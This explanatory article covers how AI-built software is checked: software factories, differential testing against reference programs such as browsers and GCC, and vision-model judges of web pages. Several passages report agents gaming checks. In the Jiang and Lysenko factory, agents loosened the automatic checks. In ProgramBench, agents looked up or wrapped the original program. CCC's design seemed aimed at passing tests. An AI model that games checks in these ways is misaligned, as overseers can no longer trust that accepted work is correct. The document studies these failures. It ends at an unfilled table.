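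The Stanford article's other objection concerns responsibility: "Existing legal frameworks assume someone, somewhere, looked at the work." If an access-control system fails because of a line of code that no person saw, the blame could fall on the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the line, or the company that sold the product. Customers also cannot easily judge the risk beforehand. A vendor can truthfully tell them that agents tested the software against imitation services and that it scored above a threshold, but no industry standard defines a sufficient score. Contracts still disclaim liability in the same words as when people wrote and reviewed every line. The article suggests a warranty tied to satisfaction scores or to the accuracy of the imitation services, but no vendor offers one, and insurers have no category for pricing it.

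The article overstates the claim that no human wrote the tests, because it also describes people curating the scenarios. Somebody at StrongDM decided which situations the software had to handle. If no scenario covered departing contractors, people can ask the company why, even though nobody read the faulty line of code.

A member of the team gave much the same answer in May, in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026): people remain "on the hook" for what they ship, but "one layer up", deciding what should exist, designing the checks and investigating the failures. The essay also recommends practices that would make a failure easier to trace. The builder must not be able to change the check. For a bug fix, the check has to fail before the change and pass afterwards. An agent that cannot reproduce a reported bug should stop without changing anything, because otherwise it may invent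 a bug and repair that. Each proposed change comes with the plan, the failing and passing runs, and a note on remaining doubts.

This is milder than the February rules. The essay allows risky changes to wait for a person's approval, and it expects people to judge whether a change does the right thing, though not to read every line. It also acknowledges that a verifier can check the wrong condition, an agent can learn to satisfy the harness instead of the user, and a copied service can drift from the real one. A company that accepts responsibility one layer up gives its customers someone to hold to account, but they still cannot tell how often the software will fail.

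### What became of the factory

McCarthy's article, the team's pages on its methods and the May essay give no defect rate, incident rate or satisfaction score for any product. Commenters on Hacker News complained about the missing numbers at the time, and a former customer objected to the no-review rule in a core security product. Outsiders can inspect one result, the code StrongDM released for CXDB, a program that stores agents' conversations and the output of their tools. Willison put it at about 32,000 lines. StrongDM published only a specification for Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory. Users can give that specification to their own agents to build.

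Before any of this appeared, StrongDM had agreed to be bought by Delinea, which manages identities and access rights. Delinea announced the purchase in January 2026 and completed it in March. McCarthy now runs a company called Diffusion and, according to a speaker profile on Sched, works on software factories for "high-consequence settings". Delinea has joined with Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, to offer a system in which an identified person must approve high-consequence actions by agents, including the release of software from an AI factory. Auditors can then identify who approved a release, although that person can approve it without reading the code.

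Few other companies could supply the missing figures. According to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, only a few have written publicly about building software without any human reading the code. At PostHog, which makes tools for software developers, agents write about 70% of the proposed code changes, and people still skim at least 80% of those.

### Factories that reported their mistakes

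Two case studies from late 2026 do report errors in accepted work, although people kept some part in both. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a factory that one person built and runs for six projects, mostly in healthcare and elder care. One of its tasks was to fix software that kept asking for clarification after the user had given it. Hua wrote 73 checks before the fix existed and hid them from the agents. The original software failed 50. Hua's factory and a general-purpose agent program each produced a fix, and both fixes passed all 73 checks. Yet in one of them, a page still displayed "clarification needed" after the user had answered. None of the checks covered that page in that state.

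This evidence covers one defect, with one attempt per system, and Hua designed, operated and evaluated the factory. It still shows that checks can miss an obvious fault even when the builder has never seen them or received feedback from them. Hua also moved the checking to a separate machine, which signs each result so that an agent cannot forge a pass. In trials, the system rejected altered and outdated results. Hua has no data on whether this reduces false acceptances in daily use, and signing the results cannot catch faults that the checks miss.

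In *Instant Software Factories*, Jiang and Lysenko (2026) followed two larger factories run by one organization for about two weeks each. In the first, some 30 agents maintained a tool that applies security patches. The agents started on a schedule and coordinated through GitHub, a website where developers store code and discuss changes. Changes merged into the product rose from about 2 a day to 35. Agents reported 95% of the new issues, and merged changes closed 450 issues as fixed.

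At least 25 of those 450 fixes, or 5.6%, were wrong, counting only the errors that somebody found. Seventeen broke another case of the same issue, and eight left part of it unrepaired. The factory's own bug-hunting agents found most of these errors, and 22 were reported within a day of the merge, but seven reached users unrepaired. Nobody reopened any of the 25 original issues, so counting reopened issues would have given an error rate of zero. In the second factory, which repaired its own testing system, 3 of 14 fixes failed when the researchers replayed them.

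Both factories required human approval, so these figures do not cover unreviewed software. The approval may have added little, though, since one reviewer in the patching factory approved 502 changes without asking for a correction. Agents also wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the automatic checks that every change had to pass, and two model raters judged that seven of these loosened the checks. In other cases agents moved slow tests from before the merge to a nightly run, which sped up the work but meant that faults were found later. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign of deliberate cheating, but they did not examine whether the altered checks let the 25 errors through.

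The researchers now plan to test whether hidden checks help. They will randomly assign each proposed change in the patching factory to either the usual checks, which agents can modify, or held-out tests, which agents can neither see nor edit. For 14 days after each merge, bug hunters who do not know which checks a change went through will look for faults that escaped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5.6% to 2.8%, the researchers need more than 800 fixes in each group, which would take about three months. With 800 fixes per group, those rates would mean roughly 45 escaped faults against 22. The bug hunters will miss some faults, so the measured rates will again be minimums, but the two groups can still be compared if the hunters miss a similar share in each.

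## Using an existing program as the judge: browser text layout and a C compiler

StrongDM's team checked its imitation services by trying the same actions on the real ones. The same comparison can test a whole product if a trusted program, called the reference, already does everything the product should do. In this method, called differential checking, any disagreement with the reference counts as a fault in the new product.

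When an existing program is the judge, nobody has to work out the expected results. A trusted bill-splitter could supply the correct shares for every total up to 10,000 cents and every group of up to 20 people. That gives 200,000 tests, including 1,001 cents split among three people. The existing program also does not depend on how the builder read the specification, so a builder that misunderstood the rule about leftover cents would fail even if its own tests contained the same misunderstanding.

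### Predicting how browsers wrap text

A web page that displays thousands of comments needs the height of each one to place the next. The height depends on where the browser breaks the lines, and reading it from the browser can force a recalculation of the whole page's layout. For 500 pieces of text, this can take 30 milliseconds or more, long enough to make scrolling stutter. Pretext, a library that the programmer Cheng Lou announced on 27 March 2026, calculates the height without reading it from the browser. According to VentureBeat (2026), Lou built it with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude.

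Pretext measures the width of each piece of text, usually a word, once and stores it. For any column width, it adds up the stored widths until the next word no longer fits, then starts a new line. It multiplies the number of lines by the line height to get the height of the paragraph. Once the widths are stored, laying out 500 texts takes about 0.09 milliseconds.

The hard part is breaking lines exactly where a browser would. Thai has no spaces between words, some Japanese punctuation must not begin a line, and a single emoji can consist of several characters. Browsers already handle this, so Lou used them as the reference. Lou, quoted in *Pretext* (Willison, 2026), describes showing Claude Code and Codex how browsers laid out the text. The agents then measured and adjusted the code at every significant column width over a few weeks.

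For each test, the browser lays out an ordinary text element with the same text, font and column width, and the harness compares the element's height with the predicted height. The main grid combines 4 fonts, 8 font sizes, 8 column widths and 30 texts, for 7,680 cases. According to Pretext's documentation, all of them were correct in each of Chrome, Safari and Firefox as of 27 March 2026.

### What 7,680 matches leave open

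A matching height shows only that Pretext got the number of lines right. Suppose a column has room for exactly ten characters of equal width, and the text is "Send money now". The browser puts "Send money" on the first line and "now" on the second. If Pretext slightly overestimates the width of "money", it puts "Send" on the first line and "money now" on the second. Both versions have two lines, so the test passes.

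This error does not affect an application that needs only the height. But Pretext can also return the text of each line so that a program can draw the lines itself, and then readers would see the wrong break. VentureBeat called the library's accuracy pixel-perfect, but a comparison of heights cannot establish that.

The 7,680 cases also contain only 30 texts, each in 256 combinations of font, size and width. Testing more fonts or widths would not reveal a fault that affects only characters missing from those texts. A short text in a wide column fits on one line, so it passes even if the measured widths are quite inaccurate.

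The project chose the 7,680 cases itself, and its agents had spent weeks removing mismatches with browsers, so the perfect score does not establish a failure rate for real web pages. The documentation describes the score as effectively a "regression gate", a check that a change has not broken a case that used to work. A perfect score on the same number of cases, drawn at random from real web pages after the work ended, would put the failure rate below about 0.04%, with 95% confidence.

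The grid contains only named fonts, so it also leaves out `system-ui`, a font setting known to be unreliable. On a Mac, `system-ui` stands for the operating system's own font, which comes in several variants, and Pretext may measure one variant while the browser displays another. The documentation tells users to choose a named font instead.

Willison reports that the project also tested longer texts, first by laying out the whole of *The Great Gatsby* in several browsers and later by using long public-domain texts in languages including Thai, Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Arabic. A book is a stronger test of a language than a few selected sentences because it contains thousands of word combinations that nobody picked. For Thai, Khmer and Myanmar text, Pretext's documentation describes checks of the line breaks themselves, which would catch the "Send money" error. But it gives no pass rate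 for any of the long texts, so the perfect score applies only to the grid.

### When the browser measurements misled

Pretext takes its word widths from the canvas, the part of a browser that programs use for drawing. The canvas and the page use the same font software, but on Macs, Chrome and Firefox make emoji wider on the canvas than on the page at font sizes below 24 pixels. If each emoji were measured two pixels too wide, a row of ten would seem 20 pixels too long, and Pretext could start a new line too early. To correct this, Pretext measures one emoji both ways for each font setting and subtracts the difference. In Safari the two widths agree, so subtracting the same amount there would introduce an error.

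The browsers also differ in how much too wide a line can be before it wraps. Pretext allows 0.005 pixels in Chrome and Firefox, and 1/64 of a pixel, about 0.016, in Safari. A line that is 0.01 pixels too wide therefore fits in Safari but wraps in the other two. The same paragraph can have two correct heights, depending on the browser, and fixing a mismatch in one browser can cause one in another.

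In *What Pretext Reinforced About AI Loops*, the commentator Balić (2026) describes how the project classified mismatches before changing the code. Some came from unclean texts, some from misleading diagnostic tools, and some from wrong rules about where a line may break. A few came from limits of the method itself. In Arabic, for instance, a letter's shape and width depend on the letters next to it, so the widths of separately measured pieces do not always add up to the width of the line.

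An agent that treats every mismatch as a fault in the library will write code for all of these. If an invisible character in a badly copied text caused the mismatch, the new code may make the library worse on clean texts. Even when the library was at fault, the project did not keep many of the repairs. Balić reports that some worked well on one case but failed in a wider sweep, and that the project discarded most of what it tried. The agents would reduce a failure to one text, font, width and browser, and test a possible fix on that case before running the full set.

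This loop had a person in it throughout, unlike the harnesses in Anthropic's and StrongDM's experiments. Lou kept prompting the models, and in Balić's account a person had to judge whether a repair expressed a real rule of text layout or only fit the failing case. Somebody also had to decide whether a failing text was unclean enough to reject, which needs care because removing a failing text improves the score just as well as repairing the library.

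A fixed design rule limited the second step, working out the lines, to arithmetic on stored widths. This kept the library fast and prevented an agent from reaching perfect agreement by reading the height from the browser, the slow operation that Pretext was built to avoid.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. In February 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents built a C compiler with much less supervision than Pretext's agents had. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he gave 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of writing a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

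Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared version. It claimed a task by writing a small file, so that the others would choose something else. No agent coordinated the work, and none had internet access. Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions produced about 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000.

The harness had no acceptance rule. A script restarted each agent whenever it finished, so the loop could not converge, and Carlini had to decide when to end the experiment. By then the compiler was near the limit of what the model could do, and new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked.

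Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He found existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, and added tests for mistakes the agents kept making. The finished compiler, which users call CCC, passed 99% of the tests in most of these suites. It could also compile the database SQLite, the game Doom, and a version of Linux 6.9 that starts on three kinds of processor.

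### Using GCC to find the faulty file

Each agent could work on a separate failure in the test suites, but the only test for the kernel was whether it started. Every agent therefore hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a widely used C compiler. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with CCC. If the resulting kernel failed, CCC had compiled at least one file incorrectly.

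Suppose the kernel has 2,800 files and CCC compiles three of them wrongly. If CCC compiles everything, the kernel always fails and any file could be responsible. If CCC compiles a random 140 files and GCC compiles the rest, about 86% of the resulting kernels work, and any failure can be traced to those 140 files. The harness can then find a faulty file in about eight more builds by repeatedly switching half of the remaining candidates to GCC. Agents with different random selections also tend to find different bugs.

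Some bugs appeared only when CCC compiled both files in a particular pair. For example, CCC's code might leave stray bits next to a number it passes on and also read those bits when it receives a number. If GCC's code does neither, the kernel fails only when CCC compiles both files. Carlini needed a further search to find such pairs.

In this arrangement GCC supplies trusted parts, and the test is whether the kernel runs correctly. This test is coarser than comparing outputs, because a kernel can start and pass its checks even if CCC has mistranslated a function that runs only when a disk fails.

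### What outside users found

Other people began testing CCC as soon as Anthropic released it. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that the example program in CCC's own instructions, which prints a greeting, did not compile on newly installed Fedora or Ubuntu systems because CCC did not search the right folders for two standard files. A compiler's behaviour depends on the machine it runs on as well as the code it receives, so a comparison on one machine does not test how the compiler behaves on others.

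In the same outside test, CCC compiled all 2,844 C files of a Linux 6.9 kernel without an error. The linker, which combines the compiled files, then failed with 40,784 errors. The compiled files contained faulty entries in the tables that the linker uses. Carlini had warned that CCC's own assembler and linker were still buggy and had used GCC's for the demonstration, which may explain why the demonstration kernel started but this one could not be built.

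The SQLite that CCC compiled did work, giving the same query results as a version compiled with GCC. But a set of 42 database operations took 2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds for the version GCC compiled without optimization. One query took 7,432 seconds of that time, compared with 0.047 seconds in GCC's version. According to harshanu.space, the difference arises because CCC generates inefficient code that makes each step perhaps ten times slower, and this slowdown is repeated over about a billion steps.

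That explanation doesn't work, because making every step ten times slower makes the whole query only ten times slower, however many steps there are. GCC's version also could not have completed a billion steps in 0.047 seconds. The two versions probably did different amounts of work. For instance, CCC might have mistranslated the part of SQLite that picks a fast way to search, so the program checked every row instead. The results would still be correct, so a harness that compares only results would pass it. A time limit relative to the reference, such as 20 times GCC's running time, would have exposed the problem.

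Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is a satirical article with real measurements. Eight standard benchmark programs ran on average more than 70% slower when compiled with CCC than with GCC, and one of the CCC-compiled programs consistently crashed on an Arm processor. CCC also accepted code with mismatched types that GCC refused to compile. A test set containing only programs that GCC accepts cannot reveal this fault, because it includes no code that the new compiler should reject.

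### Random programs as a held-out test

Small handwritten examples made CCC look better than it was. The blogger shbhmrzd (2026) compared CCC with GCC in *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC*, using programs that exercised features such as memory layout, macros and decimal arithmetic. The programs behaved the same under both compilers except in one case of extreme recursion, where CCC's code crashed and GCC's optimized code did not.

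CCC failed more often on randomly generated programs than on most test suites. Csmith and YARPGen are tools that generate random C programs for testing compilers. With Csmith, the tester compiles each program with two compilers and compares the results. YARPGen calculates the correct result while it generates the program, so it needs no second compiler. Regehr (2026), whose research group made both tools, cites a bug report in which CCC mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. These figures are not directly comparable with CCC's 99% pass rate on most test suites, since one random program can exercise many more combinations of features than a typical test. But someone who had seen only the suite results would not have expected CCC to fail on about 14% of Csmith programs.

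Regehr ran YARPGen repeatedly, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and gave it to Codex to fix the bug. In one case, CCC divided unsigned numbers by a fixed number using a fast method that is valid only up to 2,147,483,647, but unsigned numbers can be twice as large. Tests that divide only small numbers would miss this bug. Regehr thought most of the bugs were mistakes that a programmer might make after not reading the C standard carefully.

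After 11 repairs, Regehr found no further mistranslations in about 200,000 new YARPGen programs. He then switched to Csmith, whose programs had played no part in the repairs, and found none in about 200,000 of those either. Csmith served as a second hidden set, like the one suggested for StrongDM's scenarios, and showed that the repairs were not limited to YARPGen's programs. If CCC still mistranslated more than one Csmith program in about 67,000, the chance of 200,000 clean results would be less than 5%.

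This bound applies only to the kinds of programs that Csmith generates. Both tools cover a subset of C, and Regehr expects more bugs outside it. Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, read CCC's code for *The Claude C Compiler* and found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests. He concluded that CCC would not generalize well beyond its test suite. Still, 11 small repairs were enough for the subset of C that the tools cover, which tempers his conclusion.

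A second compiler shows why it matters to generate new programs after the repairs. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had agents write a C compiler using DeepSeek V4 Flash, at a model cost of $44.38. They used Clang as the reference for 100 Csmith programs. At first 61 passed, 29 did not compile, 6 were mistranslated and 4 ran out of time under both compilers. After repairs, 93 passed and the other 7 ran out of time under both compilers, so there were no results to compare for those 7. A later version passed the same 93.

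Both later checks reused the original 100 programs, so the compiler's success rate on new ones is unknown, though Csmith could easily have generated another 100.

### Choosing what to ask the reference

A reference gives an answer only for inputs that somebody tries. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. So the builder or the harness has to choose inputs that are likely to reveal differences. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026), a paper on recovering source code from compiled programs, recommends using the original program to search for such inputs instead of relying on a supplied set of tests.

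Agents have often chosen poorly what to test. In *ProgramBench* (2026), Yang, Lieret and colleagues gave agents a working program and its documentation and asked them to rebuild it from scratch. The agents could run the original as often as they wanted. The researchers then compared each copy with the original on hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program. In May 2026, none of nine models passed every hidden test for any of the 200 programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. GPT 5.4 used only 16 model calls per task on average, although the limit was 1,000 steps, so the limit did not stop it from running the original more often.

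An agent with access to the reference program may also copy it or hide it inside the new program. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reprints the ProgramBench instructions, which forbid agents to look up the source code, install the original, or wrap it in a program that passes requests along. When the ProgramBench researchers allowed internet access as an experiment, model judges flagged 20% to 36% of the attempts by the three stronger models as cheating, mostly for looking up source code. The judges disagreed on many attempts, so the researchers cut off internet access instead of relying on detection.

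CCC also uses this shortcut, and openly declares it. Starting Linux on an ordinary PC requires a small piece of code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. CCC's version took up more than 60, so GCC compiles that piece instead. Comparing the result with GCC's output will always succeed for that piece, because GCC produced both.

### When the reference is wrong or silent

A reference program can have bugs too. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) introduced Csmith in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* and found that every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid programs. Mature compilers still have such bugs, and in a 24-hour test *GapForge* (2026) found one mistranslation in GCC and three in LLVM, which Clang is built on, along with eight crashes. It compiled each program at four optimization levels and looked for inconsistent results, so it did not have to trust a second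 compiler.

If GCC translates a program wrongly and the new compiler translates it correctly, differential checking rejects the correct version. A builder that repairs its code until the two agree will copy GCC's bug. The two compilers may also share a bug from the start. Lattner notes that the source code of GCC and LLVM was evidently in Claude's training data, and that CCC follows their designs closely. If Claude learned a bug from one of these compilers and repeated it in CCC, comparing CCC with that compiler would not reveal it. Comparing with several references helps when their bugs differ, but if GCC and Clang disagree, somebody has to consult the C standard.

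Two compilers can disagree about a program without either being wrong, because C leaves the result of some operations undefined. For example, when a program adds 1 to the largest signed integer, one compiler may produce a negative number, and another may assume that the case never occurs and remove code that checks for it. One of Regehr's shortened test programs contained an undefined operation, and Codex went badly wrong trying to fix a bug that did not exist. Regehr noticed and discarded the work, but an unattended loop might have kept it.

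Developers may deliberately choose to copy the reference program's faults. The developers of the Ladybird web browser are moving parts of it from C++ to Rust. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes using hundreds of small prompts to direct Claude Code and Codex as they translated part of the browser's JavaScript engine. The Rust version had to match the C++ version byte for byte, including the intermediate code that each generates before running a program. It caused no new failures in more than 65,000 tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side, to compare them on inputs that no test author had thought of.

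Under this rule, the Rust code generator has to reproduce any bug in the C++ one, and Kling ranks compatibility slightly above correctness for now. This makes sense for a translation, because users of the old version see no change and the developers can fix inherited bugs later. But once they add a JavaScript feature to the Rust version alone, the comparison will fail on every page that uses it. The developers then have to define the correct behaviour some other way or exclude those pages from the comparison.

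The method therefore suits translations, replacements and faster versions of existing software, where somebody already trusts the old behaviour and wants to keep it. Pretext qualifies because browsers calculate the right text heights, but too slowly. Anthropic's game maker had no existing program to be compared against, because the planner had just invented the product.

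## Web pages judged by a vision model

Most new web pages, like Anthropic's game maker, have no existing program that shows how they should look. A request for a bakery's home page has thousands of acceptable answers, though a person can often tell a good page from a bad one at a glance. Developers who automate the loop use a vision model, a language model that also accepts images, to make this judgment.

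The harness opens the builder's page in a browser and takes a screenshot. The vision model, often called a visual critic, compares the screenshot with the request and describes what is wrong. The builder revises the code, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic's design evaluator worked this way, and *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes current systems from earlier ones by their use of feedback from the rendered page.

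### Three rounds of criticism at Amazon

Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, measured such a loop at Amazon. They used 600 requests from WebDev Arena, a site where people ask for web pages and vote on the results. They tested three models as the builder, always with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the visual critic. The visual critic saw the request and the screenshot but not the code. A second critic, running on the same model as the builder, turned the visual critic's remarks into advice about the code.

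The loop ran for three rounds with no acceptance rule, and the harness then returned whichever of the four versions had the highest score from a separate judge, also a vision model. The judge gave two marks from 1 to 10 using only the screenshot, one for how well the page met the request and one for how good it looked. It gave two more marks for the code, and the score was the average of all four.

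| Builder | First draft | After round 3 | Best version by the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model | 5.24 | 5.69 (+8.7%) | 6.17 (+17.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.44 | 7.86 (+5.7%) | 8.16 (+9.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.58 | 8.05 (+6.1%) | 8.40 (+10.8%) |

The paper's largest reported gain, 17.8%, was for the weakest builder. It amounts to less than one point on the ten-point scale and depends on letting the judge pick the best version of each page. If the four versions of a page were equally good but the judge's scores varied at random with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score would be about half a point too high on average. For the small model, the best version scored 0.48 points more than the third-round version. Part of that difference is probably real, because a revision can make a page worse and the harness can then return to an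 earlier version. But the harness picked the winners using the same scores that were used to measure the gain, so separating improvement from luck would require judging the winning pages again.

With Sonnet as the builder, the best version came after at least one round of criticism for 86% of requests. Chance also explains much of this result. If all four versions were equally good, this would happen 75% of the time, and slightly more often in this harness because it gives ties to the later version.

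The judge was a separate step from the critic, and the builder never saw the judge's comments. But Sansford and colleagues do not say which model the judge used, so it may have been the same one as the critic. The judge also looked at the same screenshot as the critic and had similar instructions about layout, colour and typography. If both miss a fault, it does not lower the score.

### How often the judges agree with people

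Sansford and colleagues tested the judge on 200 pairs of pages for which WebDev Arena users had a clear preference. The judge gave the users' preferred page the higher score in 69.5% of pairs and the lower score in 22%, and it scored the rest equally. A simpler judge that gave one overall score agreed with the users in 48.5% of pairs, mainly because it produced many more ties. No person compared the first drafts with the refined pages. The judge may be less reliable in the loop, where it must compare successive versions of one page, because those versions probably differ less than the two pages in these pairs.

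Other studies found similar agreement. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), the best judge agreed with experts on 70.34% of comparisons. *WebVR* (2026) had models recreate web pages from videos. Giving its judges a list of specific things to check raised their agreement with design experts from 59%–67% to 77%–87%.

The loop also makes its largest improvements in what a single screenshot can show. The builder had instructions to make all content visible at once and avoid pop-ups. Of 7,300 critiques, 43% mainly concerned visual polish and 26% missing elements, but only 4% interactivity and 1% how the page adapts to different screens. A screenshot can't show whether a button works. With the small model as builder, the score for code quality fell by 3% over the three rounds while both scores for appearance rose. With the two Claude builders, code quality rose too.

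Asking the small model to revise its page without critique raised its score by only 1.5%, compared with 6.2% for one round with the critics. That comparison removes both the picture of the page and the critics' advice. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026) removed only the feedback from the rendered page, in a three-round loop with another small model, and the visual accuracy score fell by 3.7 points, from 58.1 to 54.3. Stronger builders may need the picture less. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra drew pictures by writing code and passed 83.0% of the structural checks without seeing its drawings, compared with 85.6% when it could see them.

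### Copying a page from a screenshot

A judge has more information when it can compare a page with a picture of the intended result. *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trained a small model to turn a screenshot of an interface into code. The model writes a draft, and the harness renders it. The model then receives the target screenshot, its code and a picture of the rendered page, and rewrites the code to make the page look more like the target.

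Vision models also score the pages. OpenAI's o4-mini rates each page's similarity to the target from 0 to 100, and a score of at least 80 counts as success. To decide whether a revision helped, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the old and new versions with the target and picks the closer one. Yang and colleagues found single scores too noisy to train the model well, so they rewarded the attempts that won the most comparisons with other attempts at the same page.

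The share of successful pages rose with the number of rounds:

| Test pages | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 real web pages | 66% | 68% | 70% | 73% | 74% |
| Synthetic pages | 92% | 97% | 97% | not reported | not reported |

On the real pages, four extra rounds produced about nine more successes. In the paper's main results, the finished model scores 76.5% on its first drafts of the same 115 pages, so the figures by round probably come from an earlier version of the model or a different set-up.

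The averages also include many pages that got worse. In each of four rounds, only 63% to 66% of revisions improved the page. Revisions raised the score 74.5% of the time when a page started below 80, but only 53.1% of the time when it had already reached 80. A harness that keeps revising pages after they pass is therefore only slightly more likely than not to raise their scores with each revision.

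The judge was also lenient. On 80 difficult pages, it accepted 98% of those that people rated highly, and 82% of all the pages it accepted had been rated highly by people. Together with the overall agreement of 82.3%, these figures imply that people approved about 60 of the 80 pages, and that the judge accepted 59 of those and 13 of the other 20. In the formula for the wrong share, a is therefore 0.98 and b is about 0.65. At these rates, if people had approved only half the pages, about 40% of the accepted ones would have been wrong.

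The scorer was only partly independent of the training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the revisions in the final test, had also supplied the example judgments used to train the model that rewarded the builder. Four vision models ranked the tested builders in the same order, but a judge can rank builders correctly over hundreds of pages and still be wrong about many individual pages.

### Repairs that damage the rest of the page

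Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation*, ran a plain loop of this kind for 15 rounds with stronger builders. On the same 115 real pages, GPT-5.4 gained about two points out of 100 by the second round but finished slightly below its first draft. On a set of simpler pages, GPT-5.4 peaked after one round and ended 1.8 points below its first draft, while GPT-5.2 scored below its first draft in every round.

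This happens because the parts of a page depend on each other. Widening one box can push its neighbour onto the next line, which moves everything underneath. In one example, the builder tried to correct the position of a grey bar and rescaled the whole page. Xiong and colleagues therefore had a model list the visible faults, choose one for each round and keep a record of earlier choices. After ten rounds, this method scored higher than the plain loop in 15 of 18 combinations of model and test set, and its average lead across all 18 was 1.2 points. Weaker builders gained more from the plain loop. For instance, Qwen3-VL-32B still scored 6.4 points above its draft after ten rounds on the hardest pages.

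### A button 12 pixels out of place

A layout can also be checked without a vision model. Suppose the "Pay" button on a checkout page should line up with the left edge of the card-number field above it. It does at window widths of 1,280 and 375 pixels, but at 768 pixels, roughly the width of a tablet, a styling mistake pushes it 12 pixels to the right.

A pixel comparison needs an approved screenshot for each width. If the button is a solid rectangle 120 pixels wide and 40 high, the shift changes a 12-by-40-pixel strip on each side, or 960 pixels in total, plus a few in the label. That is about 0.1% of a 768-by-1,024 screenshot, so a check that allows differences of up to 0.5% would miss it. Any threshold low enough to catch the shift would also reject harmless changes, such as a browser update that draws the edges of letters slightly differently, which might change 1% of the pixels.

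The harness can also read each element's position from the browser. The field starts 48 pixels from the left and the button 60, so the page fails a rule that their left edges must match to within two pixels. This check needs no approved picture, but somebody has to write the rule, and it doesn't test how the button looks.

A vision model can detect a misaligned button in a screenshot without an approved picture or a rule to check it against, but it may also miss the error.

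| Check | Faults it misses | Harmless differences it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference, 0.5% tolerance | The shifted button and other small faults, and any fault already in the approved picture | A new line of text that moves everything below it, or a different photograph |
| Measured positions | White text on a white button, a broken image in a box of the right size, and anything without a rule | Transparent space that moves an element's box but nothing visible |
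| Vision model | Many small shifts and spacing errors, and whatever the screenshot does not show | Correct pages in which it sees a fault |

*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often vision models notice changes of this size. The researchers altered one style setting on a web page, such as an element's position or the roundness of its corners, and took screenshots before and after. They kept a pair only if pixels changed inside the element's measured box and nowhere else. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly named 40.7% of the changes, and no model correctly named more than 23% of the smallest ones. The number of changed pixels hardly predicted which changes the models noticed. Gemini reported a difference in only 1.6% of pairs of identical screenshots. These results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

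A harness could combine pixels with positions, as their filter does, to guard against the damage Xiong and colleagues describe. After a repair to the "Pay" button, for example, the harness could reject the new version if any pixel changed outside the button's old and new positions.

All three checks miss the fault if the harness renders the page only at 1,280 pixels. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (2026) found compatibility problems in most of the AI-generated pages it tested. Some kept their desktop layout on a small screen, and others changed layout so badly that elements overlapped. In phone apps, *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) detected about 70% of the overlapping text, cut-off text and covered controls in split-screen or folded windows.

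Pretext's agents could check their work at many column widths because comparing two heights takes almost no time. A vision model is slower. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 6.1 seconds per screenshot and $4.42 per 1,000 screenshots for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At that rate, judging one page at every width from 320 to 1,920 pixels would take 2.7 hours in sequence and cost about $7, and the harness would have to repeat this after each revision. Measuring positions at every width and showing the vision model screenshots from only a few would be much cheaper.

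### Better pictures with lower scores

The judge's score also depends on how the harness draws the design. In *GameUIAgent*, Zeng, An and colleagues (2026) had models design cards and panels for role-playing games and used GPT-4o as the judge. They drew the same 27 panels in three ways. The panels averaged 4.42 out of 10 with flat colours, but adding gradients and shadows, which made the pictures more detailed, lowered the average to 3.44.

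The designs contained overlapping elements that flat colours had partly hidden. Shading made the overlaps obvious, so the lower score described the designs more accurately. When the drawing program also moved the overlapping elements apart, the score rose to 5.96. This score is useful only if the game separates the elements in the same way, because otherwise the judge scored a picture that players will not see.

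When a picture hides faults, the builder also can't see what to repair. The loop did not improve the average score with flat colours, but raised it by almost a point with shading.

No designer checked the scores, and the judges were older models. When Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same 20 designs, the models' agreement was 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o's agreement with itself over repeated runs was 0.56. The overlaps were real, but the exact scores mostly reflect one model's opinion.

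### Faults that current models miss or invent

*ScreenProof* (Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested much newer judges. The researchers inserted faults into the code of phone screens, so they knew which element was wrong, and asked each model to mark the faults on a screenshot without seeing a target design. General faults included overlapping elements and text running off the screen. A separate test covered faults in text layout, such as letters that touch or a word broken in the middle.

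| Judge | Correct real screens flagged | Correct generated screens flagged | General faults found | Text layout faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
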